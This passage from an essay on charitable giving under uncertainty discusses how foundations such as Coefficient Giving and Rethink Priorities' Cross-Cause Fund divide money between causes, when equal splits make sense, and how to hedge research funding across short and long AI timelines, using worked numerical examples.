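Another argument appeals to fairness. In *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, Good Ventures, the foundation that is Coefficient Giving's largest funder, compares the outlooks to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree in advance to share any winnings. People with different values would have made such a deal before they knew who would be rich, so whoever became rich should honour it. The foundation proposed treating each share of its money as if it belonged to a different person. The original *Worldview Diversification* adds the practical benefit that staff who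 know several causes can move money quickly if the organisation changes its mind.

These arguments apply best to very large funders. The lottery argument doesn't apply to a donor with $10,000, who also doesn't need staff in four fields. Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors, or donors with more conviction, can sensibly concentrate on one area.

The actual allocations of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have changed considerably. In an older plan, it expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for work on the long-term future. More recent figures come from separate announcements about each programme. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity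 grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, and then to more than $150 million by that point in 2026.

In July, Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. AI safety and the programmes GiveWell recommends will therefore each get about $1 billion this year. The split was similar in 2025, when AI safety and biosecurity together received $416 million. Grants to help people and farm animals came to over $400 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

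Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion for GiveWell as a one-off surge and gives diminishing returns and expected future funding as the main reasons for it, so it would be a mistake to read these totals as a judgement that the two sides deserve equal shares. Its staff disagree on whether moral diversification played a part. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable extra form of it, while a colleague thinks the comparison of thresholds already covers everything relevant.

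Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May (Rethink Priorities 2026), is an attempt to make the division explicit. It pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how a model allocates an assumed $200 million, $2 million at a time. Each $2 million goes to the fund that ranks best when the worldviews are combined, and a fund's estimated returns fall as it receives money. Since there is no agreed way to combine worldviews into one decision, the model uses six methods, including one based on bargaining, and averages their results.

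*Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund distributed just over $700,000 in its first round. That is less than half of one step in the model, so diminishing returns from the fund's own money can't explain why it was split among several places. The split makes sense if donors see themselves as contributing to a much larger pool, or if each outlook deserves a share of even a small sum. A donor who accepts neither idea should give to whichever fund they think would do the most good with an extra dollar. Rethink Priorities also warns that reasonable changes to uncertain inputs, such as how much of the extinction risk comes from AI, can shift the allocation substantially.

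### Equal shares

Donors who don't trust any of their estimates sometimes divide money equally, and a result in finance gives this some support. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a paper by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal about an investor who has a best guess about how several assets will perform but also considers every model within some distance of that guess. As the distance grows, the plan with the best worst-case result approaches an equal split among the assets.

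A reader asked why, if the options have become indistinguishable, splitting the money equally should be better than picking one at random. The reader suggested the reason might be that it takes a larger departure from the best guess to make several options bad at once than to make one bad. The summary's author thought the answer was probably risk aversion, since one of the paper's measures penalises variation in returns.

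A small example shows how that could work. Suppose a donor estimates that two projects each save 200 lives per $1 million, and the errors in the two estimates, e₁ and e₂, are limited jointly:

e₁² + e₂² ≤ 150²

If the donor funds one project, it may save as few as 50 lives. If the donor funds both equally, the worst case is 94 lives, which happens when the two errors share the limit at about −106 each. But if each error could reach −150 regardless of the other, the worst case would be 50 either way. Splitting the money therefore raises the worst case only if the errors constrain each other, as the probabilities had to in Buchak's case.

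Equal shares also make sense only when the ambiguity about every option is very high and similar. N and L are far from meeting this condition, since the range of estimates for research is thousands of times wider than the range for bednets. According to the summary, a donor who finds one option robustly good, with relatively little ambiguity, might simply choose it. The rule is better suited to dividing money among research projects that are all equally hard to judge.

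Even there, the answer depends on how the donor lists the options. N gets half the money if the options are "N" and "research", but a quarter if the donor lists AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately. A useful lesson from the summary is that deep uncertainty is a poor reason for giving nothing, because keeping the money is also an option and its effects may be just as ambiguous. This lesson doesn't depend much on the exact list.

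### Research for short and long timelines

The best hedge in this area may be to split money between research projects. Some are useful mainly if advanced AI arrives soon and others mainly if it arrives later, and the probabilities of these two cases add up to 1. Suppose one project prepares emergency measures for the AI systems of the next few years. It saves 600 lives per $1 million if the deadline is 3.6 years away on average, and 50 if it is 25 years away. The other project takes exactly ten years and saves 51 lives per $1 million in the first case and 552 in the second, as in the earlier deadline calculations. The last column assumes that the chance of the short timeline is between 25% and 75%.

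| Plan | Short timeline | Long timeline | Range of expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency project | 600 | 50 | 188 to 463 |
| Ten-year project | 51 | 552 | 176 to 427 |
| Half to each | 326 | 301 | 307 to 319 |

The split removes nearly all the ambiguity. For a donor who thinks both timelines equally likely, it saves about 12 fewer lives in expectation than the emergency project alone, which saves 325. An expected-value maximiser with constant returns would still choose the emergency project, but a donor who dislikes ambiguity would consider the loss small compared with the reduction in ambiguity.

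Risk aversion gives no such reason to spread the money. If the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, only its overall probability matters to a donor who knows the chance of each timeline. That donor should fund whatever lowers that probability most.

A single project that works reasonably well under either timeline can also be better than a hedge. The quick project from the earlier table, which takes a year on average and has half the effect, saves 322 lives under the short timeline and 396 under the long one. That is nearly as many as the split saves under the short timeline, and many more under the long one. A donor should look for a project like this before dividing money between two specialised ones.

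Coefficient Giving funds both safety research and near-term welfare. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger describes spreading bets in AI while favouring work that seems good across many possible futures. Claire Zabel now leads a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across timelines.

Shorter timelines also affect when to fund N. Coefficient Giving expects that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that health programmes need less charity later. This is one reason it gives for spending its health budget sooner.

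A small donor who agrees with all of this still doesn't need to split a research grant. Large funders already pay for work on both timelines, so the donor can give the whole amount to whichever kind of project would make better use of the next dollar. For example, if many good proposals for the next few years lack funding, the money should go to them, even if the donor thinks a long timeline is somewhat more likely.
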